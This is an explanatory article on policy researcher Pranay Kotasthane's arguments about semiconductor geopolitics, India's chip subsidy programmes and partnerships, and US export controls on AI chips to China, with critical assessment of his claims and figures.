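# Pranay Kotasthane on semiconductor geopolitics and India's AI policy

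## Kotasthane's work and the argument of "When the Chips Are Down"

Pranay Kotasthane is an Indian policy researcher who studies the geopolitics of semiconductors. He is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bengaluru, and chairs its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. He and Abhiram Manchi, both chip engineers, wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), a short book on how chips became a matter of foreign policy. They argue that no country can make advanced chips alone, and that the billions governments now spend on building domestic chip industries will change less than those governments hope. Kotasthane has since applied that view to India's chip subsidies and AI policy, and to US controls on chip exports to China.

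Kotasthane designed chips at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm, as Schneider and Ottinger note in *India's Chip War* (2024), and left for public policy after about seven years. He gave chips little thought for a while, until Washington cut off chip supplies to the Chinese company ZTE and, in 2019, to Huawei. He recalls in *The Semiconductor Wars*, a late 2023 episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, that people had treated chips as a commodity until then. He built a course on the subject, Manchi took it, and the two spent two and a half years writing *When the Chips Are Down*. Manchi wrote the history, while Kotasthane worked on the frameworks and on why some countries succeeded where others failed. They also wanted an Indian account, because Chris Miller's popular history *Chip War* (2022) mentions India twice, by Kotasthane's count.

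Kotasthane thinks the stakes of writing a book are too high for learning as he goes, so he tries out ideas elsewhere first. He started "Technopolitik", a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, partly for that purpose. He also co-writes "Anticipating the Unintended", a newsletter on public policy, and co-hosts the Hindi-Urdu podcast "Puliyabaazi". The Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane* page lists these alongside his papers. Much of his other work consists of op-eds and long interviews. In the interviews, he often restates the book's argument and sometimes adjusts it.

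### How a chip gets made

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying a circuit of transistors, tiny switches in which a current in one place controls the current in another. A modern chip holds billions of transistors, and making a chip takes three stages, usually in different countries.

Design comes first. Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what the chip must do, license ready-made blocks from firms such as Britain's Arm, and use design software to work out where the transistors and wires should go. American firms lead in the software and in chip architecture. Much of the detailed engineering happens in India, which has about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers. Nvidia and Apple are fabless companies, which means they design and own chips but pay others to make them.

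The blueprint then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Lithography machines print the pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that use it. Each cost $180 million or more in 2023. Taiwan and South Korea lead in fabrication, while Japanese firms excel in specialised materials. In the last stage, workers package the bare silicon in a protective case, add external electrical connections and test the chip. Companies that do this for others, known as OSATs (outsourced assembly and test), cluster in East and South-East Asia.

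Companies used to do all of this themselves. Kotasthane explains why this changed with two rules of thumb. Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Rock's law that the cost of a fab doubles about every four. Over twenty years, the transistor count grows about a thousandfold (2^10) and the cost of a fab grows 32-fold (2^5). Few firms could keep paying for new fabs, so most stopped building them. Taiwan's TSMC offered to make chips to anyone's design, which spread the cost of each new fab over many customers and let companies with good ideas compete without a factory. Kotasthane regards this specialisation by comparative advantage as one of the great achievements of free trade.

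AI depends on the same supply chain. The chip developers use most to train and run AI models is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first made for video games. GPUs perform many calculations in parallel, which AI models need and general-purpose processors do poorly. "Compute" means the total computing power available for this work. A country's compute therefore depends on its access to chips that one firm designs and another makes using a third firm's machines.

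### Why chips are "metacritical"

Governments call many technologies critical, but Kotasthane and Manchi call semiconductors "metacritical" because chips matter in three ways at once. They are part of the contest between the United States and China. Economies depend on them, as the pandemic showed when carmakers could not get the chips they needed to finish their cars. Other technologies also require them, so a country short of chips falls behind in weapons, AI and telecommunications together. Much of the argument rests on this third reason, since plenty of goods are economically vital and diplomatically sensitive without every future industry depending on them.

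The chain became vulnerable because firms chose the cheapest and best supplier at each step, and nobody was responsible for what would happen if one failed. In the Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica*, an April 2026 interview with the US Embassy's magazine *SPAN*, Kotasthane sets out three risks that he and Manchi identified. One is that manufacturing and testing are so concentrated in East Asia that a local epidemic, drought or earthquake can halt industries everywhere. Another is that single firms dominate whole steps, as ASML does. He also cites design software, where he says three American companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, hold about 97 per cent of the market. He gives no year for that figure, and Mentor Graphics belongs to Germany's Siemens, so the market is concentrated but less American-owned than he suggests.

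The remaining risk is deliberate disruption. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. A government with influence over such a firm can use the chokepoint as a weapon, as the United States has done with chip technology and China with critical minerals.

Kotasthane has since argued that this third risk is limited. In *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world* (2026), he told Agarwal that leverage of this kind is a card and "its value reduces the moment you play it", because everyone else starts looking for a way round it. He gives the example of rubber. German chemists had found a way to make it synthetically by 1908, but natural rubber from South-East Asia was cheap, so nobody bothered. When Japan occupied the region in the Second World War, the West turned the old technique into an industry within a few years.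 Chokepoints probably do weaken over time, but at very different speeds, and the comparison somewhat overstates how quickly this would happen with chips. The technique for making synthetic rubber already existed, whereas ASML's machines took fifteen to twenty years of funding from governments and customers, by Manchi's account.

### Taiwan

All three risks are present in Taiwan. In the April 2026 interview, Kotasthane put the island's share of global contract-chipmaking revenue at about 80 per cent, again without saying for which year. The figure covers only chips that one company makes to another's design, so it excludes those that firms such as Intel design and make themselves. Taiwan's share includes the processor in every iPhone and, Kotasthane believes, probably the chips in advanced American jets.

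A blockade of Taiwan would be far more disruptive than the pandemic chip shortage. It would stop finished chips from leaving and materials and machine parts from arriving. TSMC relies on ASML's equipment and Japanese materials, so its fabs would struggle to keep running even without any fighting. Fabless companies would have nowhere to send their designs, and packaging plants in Malaysia would have fewer chips to package.

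Kotasthane is less alarmed than most about who would end up with Taiwan's chip factories after a war. In 2023 he said that politicians overstate Taiwan's importance. He argued that TSMC's advantage is a recipe for high yields, meaning a high proportion of working chips on each wafer, which its engineers have refined over thirty or forty years. Those engineers could take their knowledge elsewhere, and TSMC was already setting up plants in the United States and Japan. An invader would get the machines but lose the foreign suppliers that keep them running. The book quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, making the same point.

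This is a good answer to the fear that Beijing could seize TSMC and hold its customers to ransom, but a much weaker one to the fear that chip production would stop. Kotasthane estimates that a new fab produces its first chips three to five years after work on it begins, so evacuating the engineers would not replace the lost production for years. He acknowledged in 2023 that there would be a shock, and his emphasis has shifted since. At the Mizuho India Japan Study Centre's webinar *All-in on Chips* in December 2025, he said that any disruption in Taiwan would have global consequences and that this showed the need for alternatives elsewhere.

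Kotasthane objects to every large economy building its own advanced fabs. He argues that government anxiety, not market demand, is driving the rush to build them. TSMC has repeatedly complained that building in the United States costs far more than at home, though Kotasthane gives no figure for the difference. The United States also expects to be short of 300,000 engineers and 90,000 technicians by 2030. Companies whose plants have higher costs and too few orders will then keep asking for more subsidies. At the webinar, he added that the world may be heading for too much capacity in older types of chip, which would leave new fabs short of customers.

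Manchi's history includes a precedent. In the 1980s Japanese firms sold better and cheaper memory chips than American firms did, and the Reagan administration responded with tariffs, minimum prices and a demand that American firms get 20 per cent of the Japanese market. Buyers in both countries paid more, and South Korean companies undercut everyone and took the business. No policymaker had planned for Intel to turn to processors and become a giant, as it did.

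Taiwan is an awkward case for this argument. A state laboratory there, ERSO, spun off TSMC and several of its rivals, so the comparative advantage that Kotasthane wants governments to respect began as industrial policy. He admits that public money has mattered in the capital-heavy parts of the industry and that he finds this hard to reconcile with his general distrust of such schemes. He replies that nine in ten of them fail, and that Taiwan's government let private firms compete while India, China and the Soviet Union ran state companies. The point about competition is persuasive, but the nine-in-ten figure is an impression that nobody in the conversation supported with a count.

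### Siliconcraft and the forecast

Kotasthane and Manchi coined the word "siliconcraft" for the use of chips as an instrument of state power. They sort it by the government's goal and pair each tool with its likely side effects.

A government that wants to deny chips to a rival can use export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology abroad), limits on where engineers may work, bans on military use and investment screening. Kotasthane doubts that these measures will last. Export controls require companies like TSMC to turn away paying customers, which they can bear in a boom but much less easily in a slump. Bans on military use are hard to police, and a rival that is denied a technology can see exactly what it should learn to make.

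A government may instead want to outpace its rival. It can subsidise its own industry, steal secrets, poach staff or pool strengths with allies. It can also keep the rival dependent on its products, an idea that US policy towards China has since tested. A third objective is resilience for everyone, which governments can pursue by mapping who supplies whom, building partnerships and promoting open-source hardware (chip designs that anyone may use). The fourth is to influence what people in a rival state think and do, which Kotasthane says the least about.

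He presents all this as a description of what states might do, though he plainly prefers partnerships and did so before the book. In the working paper *Siliconpolitik*, Kotasthane (2021) argued that the four members of the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) should cooperate on semiconductors because each is strong in a different part of the chain. The framework is less helpful when objectives conflict, as they do when a government cuts off a rival and so gives every third country a reason to worry that it will be next, a point Kotasthane himself makes about India.

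Kotasthane and his co-author expect trade wars to become technology wars, with the American and Chinese industries separating somewhat in the most advanced fields. They expect technology companies to move closer to their governments, as Intel did when it dropped plans for a fab in China, and countries to cooperate more on chips, but mainly with friends. They also think sudden breakthroughs may come from what the political scientist Mark Taylor calls "creative insecurity," in which states spend more on innovation when threats from abroad outweigh divisions at home, as the United States did after the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

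They expect a slightly more diversified supply chain rather than full decoupling, and a general recognition that depending on one another for chips is "a boon, not a bane". They expect this because the chip industry swings between shortage and glut, and the subsidies date from a shortage. When sales fall, American suppliers will tell Washington that they must either sell to China or go under. In Kotasthane's worst case, political considerations prevail anyway, prices rise, and demand and revenue fall. Chip companies put about 15 per cent of their revenue into research, so technical progress would slow as well.

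The forecast is reasonable but rather safe, since almost any outcome short of a complete split could count as "slightly more diversified". Kotasthane also said in late 2023 that he saw no return to open trade for at least two to four years, a claim with a time frame that can be checked. By April 2026 he still stood by the forecast but expected some fragmentation at the leading edge, where duplicating the technology across rival blocs may be physically impossible for years.

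### Reception

The fullest review is by Shree Kumar, a systems architect at the software company Innominds, in a journal that has also published Kotasthane. Kumar (2024), in *Semiconductor Geopolitics*, praised the book's brevity, plain prose and Indian viewpoint, and found the siliconcraft table useful. He found it hard to disagree with the forecast. But he wanted a more detailed map of the industry from two authors who had worked in it, objected to some of their proposals for India, and thought they overrated open-source hardware. He pointed out that hardware engineers guard their designs far more closely than programmers do, and that open hardware is about where open software was twenty years ago. That criticism also applies to the framework, because open hardware is one of its few tools for resilience that does not depend on another government's goodwill.

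Bhattacharjee (2023), reviewing the book for the newspaper *Business Standard* in *Geo-economics on the frontline*, reported finishing it in one sitting and called its account of Asia's chip industries cogent, but complained that it left the future "somewhat undecided". The Takshashila Institution's *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?*, from January 2026, is an in-house review and should be read with that in mind. It recommends the book as a template for writing about the geopolitics of other technologies, but describes the chapters as "disjointed at times" and calls for a fuller treatment of India, where the government has approved several chip plants since the book came out.

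## India's chip subsidies and technology partnerships

India made several false starts in chips before December 2021, when the government launched the India Semiconductor Mission with ₹76,000 crore, then about $10 billion. The mission, an agency under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), screens proposals and pays part of the cost of those it approves. In the first phase, it offered half the cost of a fab or packaging plant, releasing its share as the company spent its own. It offered chip designers much less. They could recover up to half their eligible costs, with a ceiling of ₹15 crore (under $2 million), and then receive 4 to 6 per cent of sales for five years, the government told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024).

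In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, worth ₹127,500 crore, or about $13.2 billion by the conversion in w.media's *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme* (2026). It pays a smaller share of each plant and supports more kinds of work. Kotasthane (2026), in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right*, compared the terms:

| What the government supports | First phase | Semicon 2.0 |
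|---|---|---|
| Silicon fabs | 50% of cost | 40% |
| Display fabs, and fabs using materials other than plain silicon | 50% | 35% |
| Packaging plants | 50% | 35% if advanced, 25% if not |
| Chip design | Half of costs up to ₹15 crore, plus 4–6% of sales | Seed money up to ₹15 crore, then government equity or royalty finance, plus 9% of sales |
| Machines and materials | No separate scheme | 30% |
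| Research and training | No separate scheme | Up to 75% |

India has approved twelve plants in the first phase, with a combined investment of ₹164,000 crore, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. Nine are packaging plants, and only one is a silicon fab. Three packaging companies (Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi) had begun commercial production by July 2026. By September, five of the twelve were producing, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026).

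The silicon fab is much further behind. Tata is building it at Dholera in Gujarat with technology from Taiwan's PSMC, at a cost of ₹91,526 crore. The India Semiconductor Mission's *scheme statistics* list a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, on 110- to 28-nanometre processes. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, and TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres. *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that the fab would start with 90-nanometre technology, which is decades old. Tata had planned to start commercial production by the end of 2026, but the minister in charge now expects mid-2028, according to *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tata replied that it had always planned to start at 55 and 90 nanometres, although its parent company's annual report had named 28 as the starting point.

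PSMC's spokesman pointed out that chipmakers commonly begin with an older process. But 90-nanometre chips earn thinner margins than 28-nanometre ones, and Kotasthane has warned of a coming glut of older types of chip.

### What the government has actually spent

Kotasthane judges the chip programme by its spending. He reviewed its budget in an August 2024 issue of Technopolitik and again in February 2026 in the Takshashila Institution's *Calm Down and Keep Executing*, which compares what the government budgeted each year with what it paid out. The government pays the subsidy during construction, so unspent money is a sign that building is late.

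Much of it went unspent. Rediff Money's *India Budget* (2024) reported that the government set aside ₹6,903 crore for chips for 2024–25, the year Kotasthane examined in the first analysis. The government later cut that to ₹3,816 crore, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Budget 2025*. The February 2026 analysis shows that payments to packaging plants had risen steadily but remained well below budget, while the Dholera fab had drawn none of the money allocated to it in 2023–24 and 2024–25. Five months before the minister gave the 2028 date, Kotasthane concluded that the fab was far behind the government's projections.

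Spending on chip design also fell far short of its budget, which was already small. The government paid out nothing in 2022–23, 15 per cent of a ₹200 crore allocation in 2023–24, and 34 per cent of the allocation in 2024–25. Kotasthane's figure for 2025–26 is 52 per cent, which must be an estimate because the financial year still had almost two months left.

### Designing chips that others own

The design figures bother Kotasthane most because he thinks India's advantage lies in design. Texas Instruments opened a design centre in India in 1985, and by 2021 eight of the world's largest chip companies had one there. In the April 2026 interview that the Takshashila Institution republished, he said that engineers in India work on nearly 3,000 chips a year. But they mostly work for foreign companies, which own the resulting patents and reusable circuit designs. In a dispute, the country where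 that intellectual property is registered can stop Indian firms from using it.

In 2021, Kotasthane traced the problem to a lack of risk capital and the price of design software. Selling engineering services to a foreign chip company brings in steady income, while developing one's own chip can take years of funding and still fail. He recommends public support for Indian fabless companies, which the first phase's design scheme was supposed to provide. The scheme aimed to support 100 start-ups but approved 24 projects. He blames rules that excluded firms that had raised a lot of foreign money, left unclear what claim the government would have on a company's IP, and put C-DAC, a state computing body that designs chips itself, in charge of choosing recipients.

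Kotasthane would have dropped the ownership test altogether and funded any company registered in India, on the view that design capability comes first and Indian IP follows. Foreign companies have been building design capability in India for forty years, but not much Indian IP has followed, which weakens this argument. The stronger argument for his proposal is that if start-ups cannot find investors in India, a limit on foreign capital excludes those that have found investors abroad.

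Semicon 2.0 dropped the 50 per cent cap on foreign investment but still requires a company to be owned and controlled by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin with overseas citizenship. Kotasthane called the new scheme more coherent than the old one and praised its funding for research, training and shared design tools. He was uneasy about the government buying shares in start-ups. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, but India's public auditors treat lost money as possible wrongdoing, so officials will probably be too cautious. A subsidy on sales also doesn't help much if Indian device makers prefer foreign suppliers with a proven record. All ten categories of support now depend on the administrative capacity of one agency.

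For chips meant for defence, telecoms and other critical uses, the scheme goes further and makes the company share its IP with C-DAC, which also runs the bidding. Kotasthane grants that this keeps publicly funded designs from being sold abroad, but he expects it to drive away venture capital, since investors want a company to own its IP outright.

The rule repeats a habit Kotasthane had criticised in May 2026 in *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*, where he discussed Karthik Tadepalli's essay on ITRI, the Taiwanese research institute that seeded the island's chip industry. ITRI started small, trained people and served companies without competing with them. Kotasthane was interested in the Taiwanese planners' assumption that its spin-offs should be private firms. Indian public bodies also had good technology. C-DOT, the state telecoms laboratory, built telephone switches that could compete with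 any, and the defence company BEL developed valuable IP. But both kept the work in-house and treated private firms as vendors, so nobody built on it.

Kotasthane calls Taiwan's choice about ownership the crucial variable. A single comparison cannot establish that, and he does not try to rule out the many other differences between the two countries. His warning is still useful, but it is narrower than it first appears because the mission's largest projects are already in private hands. It applies to C-DAC and to the state's research fab in Mohali. The government has promised in several budgets to modernise the fab but has spent almost nothing on it.

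### Trade first, and packaging before fabs

Kotasthane also wants India to import more freely, because a factory cannot export competitively if it pays high duties on parts that nobody in India makes yet. In the 2023 Brookings podcast *India's technology competition with China*, he endorsed the advice of the Indian think tank ICRIER to globalise first and localise later. He said India tries to do both at once, with tariffs higher than those of Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia. It has also stayed out of the newer rounds of the World Trade Organization's agreement on duty-free electronics. In July 2024, the government moved a little in his direction by cutting duties on some raw materials for electronic components.

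More controversially, Kotasthane would extend this openness to Chinese companies. India restricted Chinese investment in April 2020, then had to make exceptions for Apple's Chinese suppliers because its own plans for phone manufacturing depended on them. He would keep China out of telecoms networks but regards most chips as harmless. He argues that hiding a backdoor only in the chips bound for India would be difficult and that engineers would probably find it.

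Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, the other guest, disagreed. Beijing has shown that it can use many kinds of trade as a weapon, she said, so India should ask of each product what it would do if China stopped selling it. By her figures, China supplied about four-fifths of India's chip imports in 2021. Her test is better, since a government can cut off supplies without tampering with any chips. Kotasthane later made his best reply, that China's curbs on rare earths had hastened the first commercial refining of heavy rare earths outside China in twenty years, but he acknowledged that China still dominates the processing.

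*When the Chips Are Down* proposes that India build up chip manufacturing over about two decades, starting with OSAT (packaging and testing) plants, then adding fabs for older generations of chip, and only then attempting fabs for more advanced chips. Packaging comes first because it needs more labour and less capital than fabrication, and because India already had experience assembling phones.

The government courted fabs and packaging plants at the same time, but events have roughly followed Kotasthane's order. Arun Mampazhy, an independent analyst, told Business Today (2026) that the nine packaging approvals were a success but also a weakness, because they left the programme lopsided. Under Kotasthane's plan, the first stage should look like that. Mampazhy also made the best case for the government's more ambitious approach, arguing that many countries without a chip industry wanted a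 high-volume silicon fab after the pandemic shortage and perhaps only India got one. The Carnegie Endowment's *India's Semiconductor Mission* (2025), published before the Dholera delay became public, found no major hiccups in the effort.

### The Quad, Taiwan and iCET

Even if all of this worked, India would still need foreign machines, materials and software. In his 2021 paper on the Quad, Kotasthane gave two reasons why no country can avoid this dependence. First, manufacturing is only one of many steps, and even Intel, which made most of its own chips, relied on 16,000 suppliers. Second, a fab that makes money today may not do so in three or four years, when the next generation of chips requires another huge investment.

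He therefore proposed that friendly countries pursue two more modest goals, which were to prevent any adversary from dominating the supply chain and to have, between them, some expertise in every part of it. The Quad had much of what this required, including Australia's minerals and India's engineers. American companies earned 62 per cent of the world's fabless revenue in 2018. Japanese firms met nearly 70 per cent of demand for etching gas, which removes unwanted material from a chip, and two of them made more than half the world's silicon wafers.

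Kotasthane wanted the four countries to pool money for fabs making chips at 28 nanometres and above, which cars and 5G radios would still need, and to give one another's fabless companies preferential access. He also proposed a joint fund to make design software cheaper, easier visas for chip engineers, and shared work on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can execute. Anyone can use RISC-V for free, and it competes with the standards that Arm and Intel control.

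The main obstacle, as Kotasthane recognised, was that each government might prefer to build its own industry, and they mostly did. He was pleased when the Quad announced a semiconductor supply chain initiative, but in 2026 he still described the American and Japanese subsidy programmes as attempts to build capacity on national terms.

The Quad also had a large gap, since none of its members could make the most advanced chips. Kotasthane proposed adding Taiwan and South Korea, using his colleague Nitin Pai's idea of "bubbles of trust" that start small and merge. He advised against waiting for them, because only the Quad countries had a clear strategic reason to stay ahead of China and the others might hedge.

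India's main chip partnership with Taiwan has come through a company, PSMC, which is giving Tata manufacturing knowledge that Tata would need years to develop alone. This supports the case for working with Taiwan. But the most advanced process in the deal is 28 nanometres, so the deal does nothing to fill the gap that made Kotasthane want to work with Taiwan.

Governments led the partnership with the United States. In January 2023 the two countries' national security advisers launched the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). In *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World*, Kotasthane (2023) found it striking that security officials were discussing hackathons, student exchanges and joint ventures in older chips and packaging. He took this to mean that the United States would now share technology with partners whose strengths complemented its own, citing the announcement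 on GE jet engines. He wrote that India's chances of receiving critical technology from the West were better than ever before. Micron's packaging plant in Gujarat fits the iCET agenda. But the American company is doing the less advanced part of its work there, with a large Indian subsidy, which falls short of sharing critical technology.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a grouping for the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips to data centres and models. India was missing from the first summit. *Inside the Tent*, published in India's World, recounts that some commentators took this as proof that Washington no longer thought India mattered much in technology. Kotasthane urged calm. India had also missed the launch of a US-led minerals partnership and joined a year later. This time, the American envoy invited India in January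 2026 and it joined in February, about two months after the launch.

He has much the same hopes for Pax Silica as for the Quad. In the April 2026 interview, he welcomed the move from separate national subsidies to a plan in which partners specialise and keep enough spare capacity to cover for one another. He thought it could make supplies of older and mid-range chips more secure, with India making and packaging some of them. He also hoped for joint research on new chip designs, including RISC-V, and for more Indian-owned fabless companies.

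He expressed these reservations even though the interview was for the US Embassy's own magazine. He said the founding documents were "heavy on vague announcements but light on executable policy". Taiwan, the most important manufacturer, and the major European economies were absent, and without such members the grouping risked being a "paper tiger". Democracies also find it hard to coordinate when each government has to show voters results at home.

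His deeper worry was that Pax Silica might divide the world into rival technology blocs, raising costs and slowing innovation without making anyone much safer. He did not think the initiative had resolved this, and it is hard to see how it could. A group that favors trusted suppliers has to treat others worse, and the worse it treats them, the more reason they have to form their own bloc. He wants a club that makes its members safer without restricting most trade with outsiders. Its members would have to agree on which few products matter, and he did not propose a list in the interview.

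### Self-reliance and dependence on Washington

The Indian government wants to make more at home than Kotasthane thinks sensible. The foreword to NITI Aayog's official roadmap, *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), calls for a "strategically sovereign" industry. The second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission aims to meet 75 per cent of India's demand for chips by 2030, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). That target looks out of reach unless officials count chips that India only packages, because the country's first silicon fab is not due to open until 2028.

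Kotasthane's case against self-sufficiency is strong, but few of his opponents want India to make everything. Pai poses a more serious challenge, arguing that technology companies working for a country's military become legitimate targets in its wars. If India's critical systems run on those companies' infrastructure, they are exposed to wars India isn't fighting. Pai concludes that India should rely less on foreign technology for such systems. Kotasthane shared the argument in his newsletter without disputing it, so the two may disagree mainly about how many systems count as critical.

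Others fear dependence on Washington in particular. Tanvi Madan, who hosted the Brookings podcast, noted that Indians remember past American sanctions and technology bans better than the help that came before them. Ray quoted a Korean saying that when whales fight, the shrimp's back breaks. Kotasthane argued on the same podcast that the United States, unlike China, is not India's adversary, and that India is more comfortable with the values that come with American technology. He has since argued that the dependence is mutual because American chip companies need Indian engineers, and that India would have little to fear from relying on others if Indian talent became a dominant force in the industry.

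This is the weakest part of his case. India's engineers do give the United States a reason not to cut the country off. But they work for American companies under private contracts, and an Indian government that tried to withdraw their labour would hurt its own citizens first. Their importance also did not stop the United States from issuing a rule in January 2025 that would have capped India's purchases of advanced AI chips, though it withdrew the rule four months later. Indian-owned designs and open standards such as RISC-V would protect India better, because they would be much harder for a foreign government to take away.

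## US controls on chip exports to China

The January 2025 rule was part of a series of American export controls that began in October 2022 and mainly targeted China. Kotasthane thinks these controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking without stopping Chinese AI, and have left countries like India less sure of their own supply. He recounts most of the history in the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a paper from April 2026:

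- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's A100.
- October 2023: It extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800, altered chips that Nvidia had been selling to Chinese customers instead. Nvidia then designs a weaker chip, the H20, to comply.
- January 2025: The outgoing administration issues the AI Diffusion Framework, which would ration AI chips across most of the world. The Trump administration drops it in May.
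- April to August 2025: The Trump administration bans the H20 in April and allows it again in July. In August Beijing tells Chinese companies to stop buying it.
- January 2026: Washington agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip, and takes 25 per cent.

The H200 terms were fairly generous, as total sales to China could reach half of US volumes, according to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*. The chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s under these terms.

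Although the US had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

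That same week, Washington restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips abroad. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Framework and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, a list that does not include India.

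### The AI Diffusion Framework

Chinese companies could get around the early controls by ordering chips through Singapore or using data centres in South-East Asia, as the American policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion* in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework tried to prevent this by controlling sales almost everywhere. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. Most of the world, including India, was in a middle tier with limits on purchases.

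Kotasthane was not very concerned at first, telling *The Hindu* in January 2025 that "all in all, it does not seem to be a big deal" (reproduced in the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*). He thought it mattered more that Washington had left India out of the trusted group, probably because chips had gone from India to Russia.

By May he was more critical. In the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, he, Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker and Ashwin Prasad welcomed the framework's end and repeated his earlier objection that it broke Tinbergen's rule. Under this rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government needs a separate policy instrument for each target, because adjusting one instrument to hit one target will often make it miss another. The framework used export controls to preserve America's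 lead in AI, manage security risks, keep American companies selling abroad and serve foreign policy. These goals conflict, since selling fewer chips abroad may protect the American lead but loses Nvidia customers and annoys their governments.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the same mixture of goals as a reasonable compromise. It recommended keeping the tiers but giving India, Israel and Poland better terms. It argued that without a general rule, smuggling would move from country to country and Washington would have to follow with new controls, perhaps in India, elsewhere in Asia or in Latin America. The November 2026 rule bears this out, since it adds four Asian countries and Brazil.

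Tinbergen's rule is also a weaker objection than it first appears, because the framework combined several instruments, including national limits, approvals for individual companies, security standards and controls on AI models. The number of goals helps explain why the framework ran to 168 pages, but doesn't show that it would have failed.

The four writers' other main objection was that middle-tier countries would resent their status and turn to open-weight models or move closer to China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned of a similar shift. The prediction was plausible, but nobody can test it because the framework itself never took effect.

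### How many chips India could have bought

The May 2025 article claims, roughly correctly, that the framework's limits were so far above Indian demand that India could have bought every chip it needed for several years. Kotasthane's April 2026 paper incorrectly states that the framework would have capped India's imports at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027.

The 50,000 figure was a national limit on one type of licence, and an agreement between the two governments would have doubled it. An Indian company could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and one with special approval could deploy up to 320,000 by 2027, outside the national limit. Kotasthane's colleagues Sahu and Rao (2025) explained this within weeks of the framework's publication in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, and noted that the Indian government was then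 planning to deploy only 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide.

The May article was still too optimistic. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that Washington would approve an Indian company without assurances from the Indian government, and the Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach the national limit quickly. Kotasthane's 2026 paper includes the mistaken figure but also makes a better argument. Washington issued the framework in January 2025, dropped it in May and still had no final replacement almost a year later. That makes it hard to plan a data centre that needs several years' supply of American chips.

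### Controls built into the chip

In the May 2025 article, Kotasthane and his colleagues also oppose hardware limits on what chips can do and the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require advanced AI chips to report their location so that the US government would learn if someone diverted them. They argue that such features would make chips more expensive and expose buyers in friendly countries to surveillance. They also argue that limits on use would block harmless work along with dangerous work, and that determined offenders might find ways around them.

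The worry about surveillance has proved reasonable. Three months later, Beijing cited possible backdoors when it told companies to stop buying the H20. A tracker required by American law would give every foreign buyer a similar reason for suspicion.

But the article also treats evasion as evidence that export controls don't work, and tracking is the most direct remedy for one kind of evasion, smuggling chips into China. Tracking would not address the article's own example, data centres in Malaysia whose main clients are reportedly Chinese. Instead of tracking, the four writers would rely on an international consensus built on open standards and voluntary disclosure, which smugglers would ignore. They also don't consider whether India might prefer trackers to quotas, which a government has less reason to impose if it knows where its chips are.

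### Where "deny chips, deny AI" breaks

Kotasthane's April 2026 paper reduces American policy to the argument that denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them will deprive it of compute, and therefore of capable AI.

Kotasthane accepts that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and is stuck at 7 nanometres, well behind TSMC. He thinks the controls may have given the United States two to three years. But in his view they have not stopped China from developing competitive AI models, as DeepSeek and Kimi have shown. Chinese companies made up for weaker chips by running more of them on plentiful electricity, designing more efficient models and assigning large numbers of engineers to the problem.

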